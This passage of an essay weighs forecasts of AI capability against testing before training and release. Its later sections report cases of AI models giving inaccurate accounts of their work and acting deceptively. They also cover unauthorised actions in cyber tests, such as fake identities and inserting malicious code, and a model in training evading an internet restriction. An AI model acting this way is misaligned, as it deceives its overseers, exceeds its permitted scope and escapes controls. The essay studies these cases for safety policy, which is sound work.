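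A trend also includes the effects of changes in training methods. OpenAI's shift to post-training made forecasts based on compute inaccurate, but the resulting models became part of the ECI's upward trend. A forecaster can extend that trend without knowing why models are improving, but then has no way to tell when the reason will stop applying.

The slope can also change. Epoch AI found that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Extending the earlier line for two years from that date would have produced a forecast about 14 points too low.

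The rate of progress may have changed again since then. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a forecast based only on compute would have missed the speedup. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of it.

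The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

A forecast of AI progress depends partly on which models' scores the forecaster can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this reading out. Most forecasters can't see the unreleased models' scores until someone publishes them.

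### Where the measures run out

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model that succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

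Changing the tasks doesn't necessarily invalidate the earlier results. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks in January, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. A more basic problem is that equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability.

Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without any unusual improvement in ability, and a forecaster who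 extrapolated that growth would overestimate later progress.

The ECI has a similar problem. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can change when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks. Claude Fable 5's score also has a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, a width equivalent to more than five months of progress.

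Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI is good evidence that models keep improving, but much weaker evidence that they improve at a constant rate. The line can still be useful for predicting the next ECI score.

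### What developers learned by testing

Some of the results that matter most for safety came from tests of trained models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the announcement followed internal evaluations. A model at the "critical" level could find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without human help.

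OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, refers to "preliminary evidence" about Astra. It doesn't include a forecast made before training, so it doesn't establish whether the result was a surprise.

The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to the user. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

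The model had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A forecast of its average benchmark score wouldn't have captured this trade-off, because persistence can raise the score while making the model less safe. OpenAI planned to use the model as a base for more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The published accounts of Jain's remarks don't mention what OpenAI had expected before training.

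OpenAI was more explicit about an earlier model, which it had trained for long tasks and let some of its staff use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and later restored limited access. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Tests on the finished model missed these failures, so a forecast from smaller models would probably have missed them too.

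Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Developers make some forecasts that they keep private. Anthropic showed METR its predictions for the metrics of future models, according to METR's summary as translated in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Publishing a few of these predictions after each release would show how often testing contradicts them. OpenAI also tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with records of internal use of its coding tool, Codex, as described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).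 Such forecasts can inform a decision about release, but they require an already trained model.

### Deciding on safety before a run

A developer that can't calculate how a model will behave still has to decide whether to train it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations that the model behaves as its developers intend.

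This plan resembles a ladder, except that good behavior in a small run doesn't give the developer a number for the large run that can be checked later, as a ladder does. If the small model behaves badly, the developer has found a problem to fix. If it behaves well, someone has to judge whether the larger model will too, given more ability and more opportunities to misbehave.

One way to set out that judgement is a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

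If developers needed a safety case before they could continue a large reinforcement learning run, the requirement would be hard to meet, because part of the case would concern a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to estimate what the model might be able to do, explain why smaller runs are a good guide, and show that its safeguards would hold if the estimate were too low. The last part matters most because it depends least on the forecast. A sandbox that would contain a much more capable model is good protection even if the developer has badly misjudged the next one.

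OpenAI's rules have moved in this direction. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it made Astra pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. It also promises to slow or stop developing systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar conditions for halting development in other companies' policies, along with evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

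### Compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers also have to decide which models to regulate, and several have based that decision on training compute because developers can estimate it before a run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models covered by either law.

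The GPT-5 episode shows a weakness in this approach. Suppose a developer would once have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a given level of ability. With the roughly tenfold reduction in compute that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, it might now need about 2 × 10^25, which is still above the European threshold but well below the Californian one. The Californian law would then no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

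A threshold can still be a reasonable first filter. It is easy to apply and hard to dispute, and it excludes thousands of small models that nobody needs to examine. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of ability every year as training methods improve, so lawmakers would have to revise it or combine it with tests of what models can do.

### Planning by forecasts and relying on tests

The best argument for planning by forecasts is that some preparations take too long to begin after a test result. Suppose the benchmark in the invented example measures a dangerous skill, and the developer wants stronger security in place before any model scores 75%. The central forecast for the largest run two years from now is 70%, but the likely range goes up to 80%, so the security should be ready before that run starts. If it takes six months to build, a developer who waits for the test result could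 have a dangerous model with inadequate security for those six months.

A forecast can be quite inaccurate and still help with this kind of decision. Broad trends such as the ECI have been steady enough for developers and governments to see that much more capable models were likely within a year or two, although experts often expected less. If a model turns out weaker than the upper end of the range, a developer that prepared for the upper end will have spent more on security than that model needed, but it will probably need the same security for the next one.

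People who rely on testing reply that forecasts cover only what someone thought to forecast. OpenAI couldn't have forecast a range for failures that its own evaluations didn't measure. The qualities that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release were also specific to that model, so a trend across the field contains no information about them. A developer that approved a release because the forecast looked safe would be taking a serious risk.

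This is a strong argument against using a forecast to clear a model for release, but a weaker one for waiting until training is over, because a model can do harm before then. OpenAI acknowledges that unauthorised actions are a danger during internal development as well as deployment. On 20 September 2026 a model in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

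Tests also involve some extrapolation. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that no group of testers can find everything that internet users will find after release, so developers have to set their thresholds on the assumption that others will get further. A model that just passes a test may not be safe enough for millions of users.

Developers therefore need forecasts to prepare for a run and tests to decide whether to continue it or release the result. They must also plan for the tests. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, and a developer has to reserve that compute and time for pauses before it knows what the monitoring will find.
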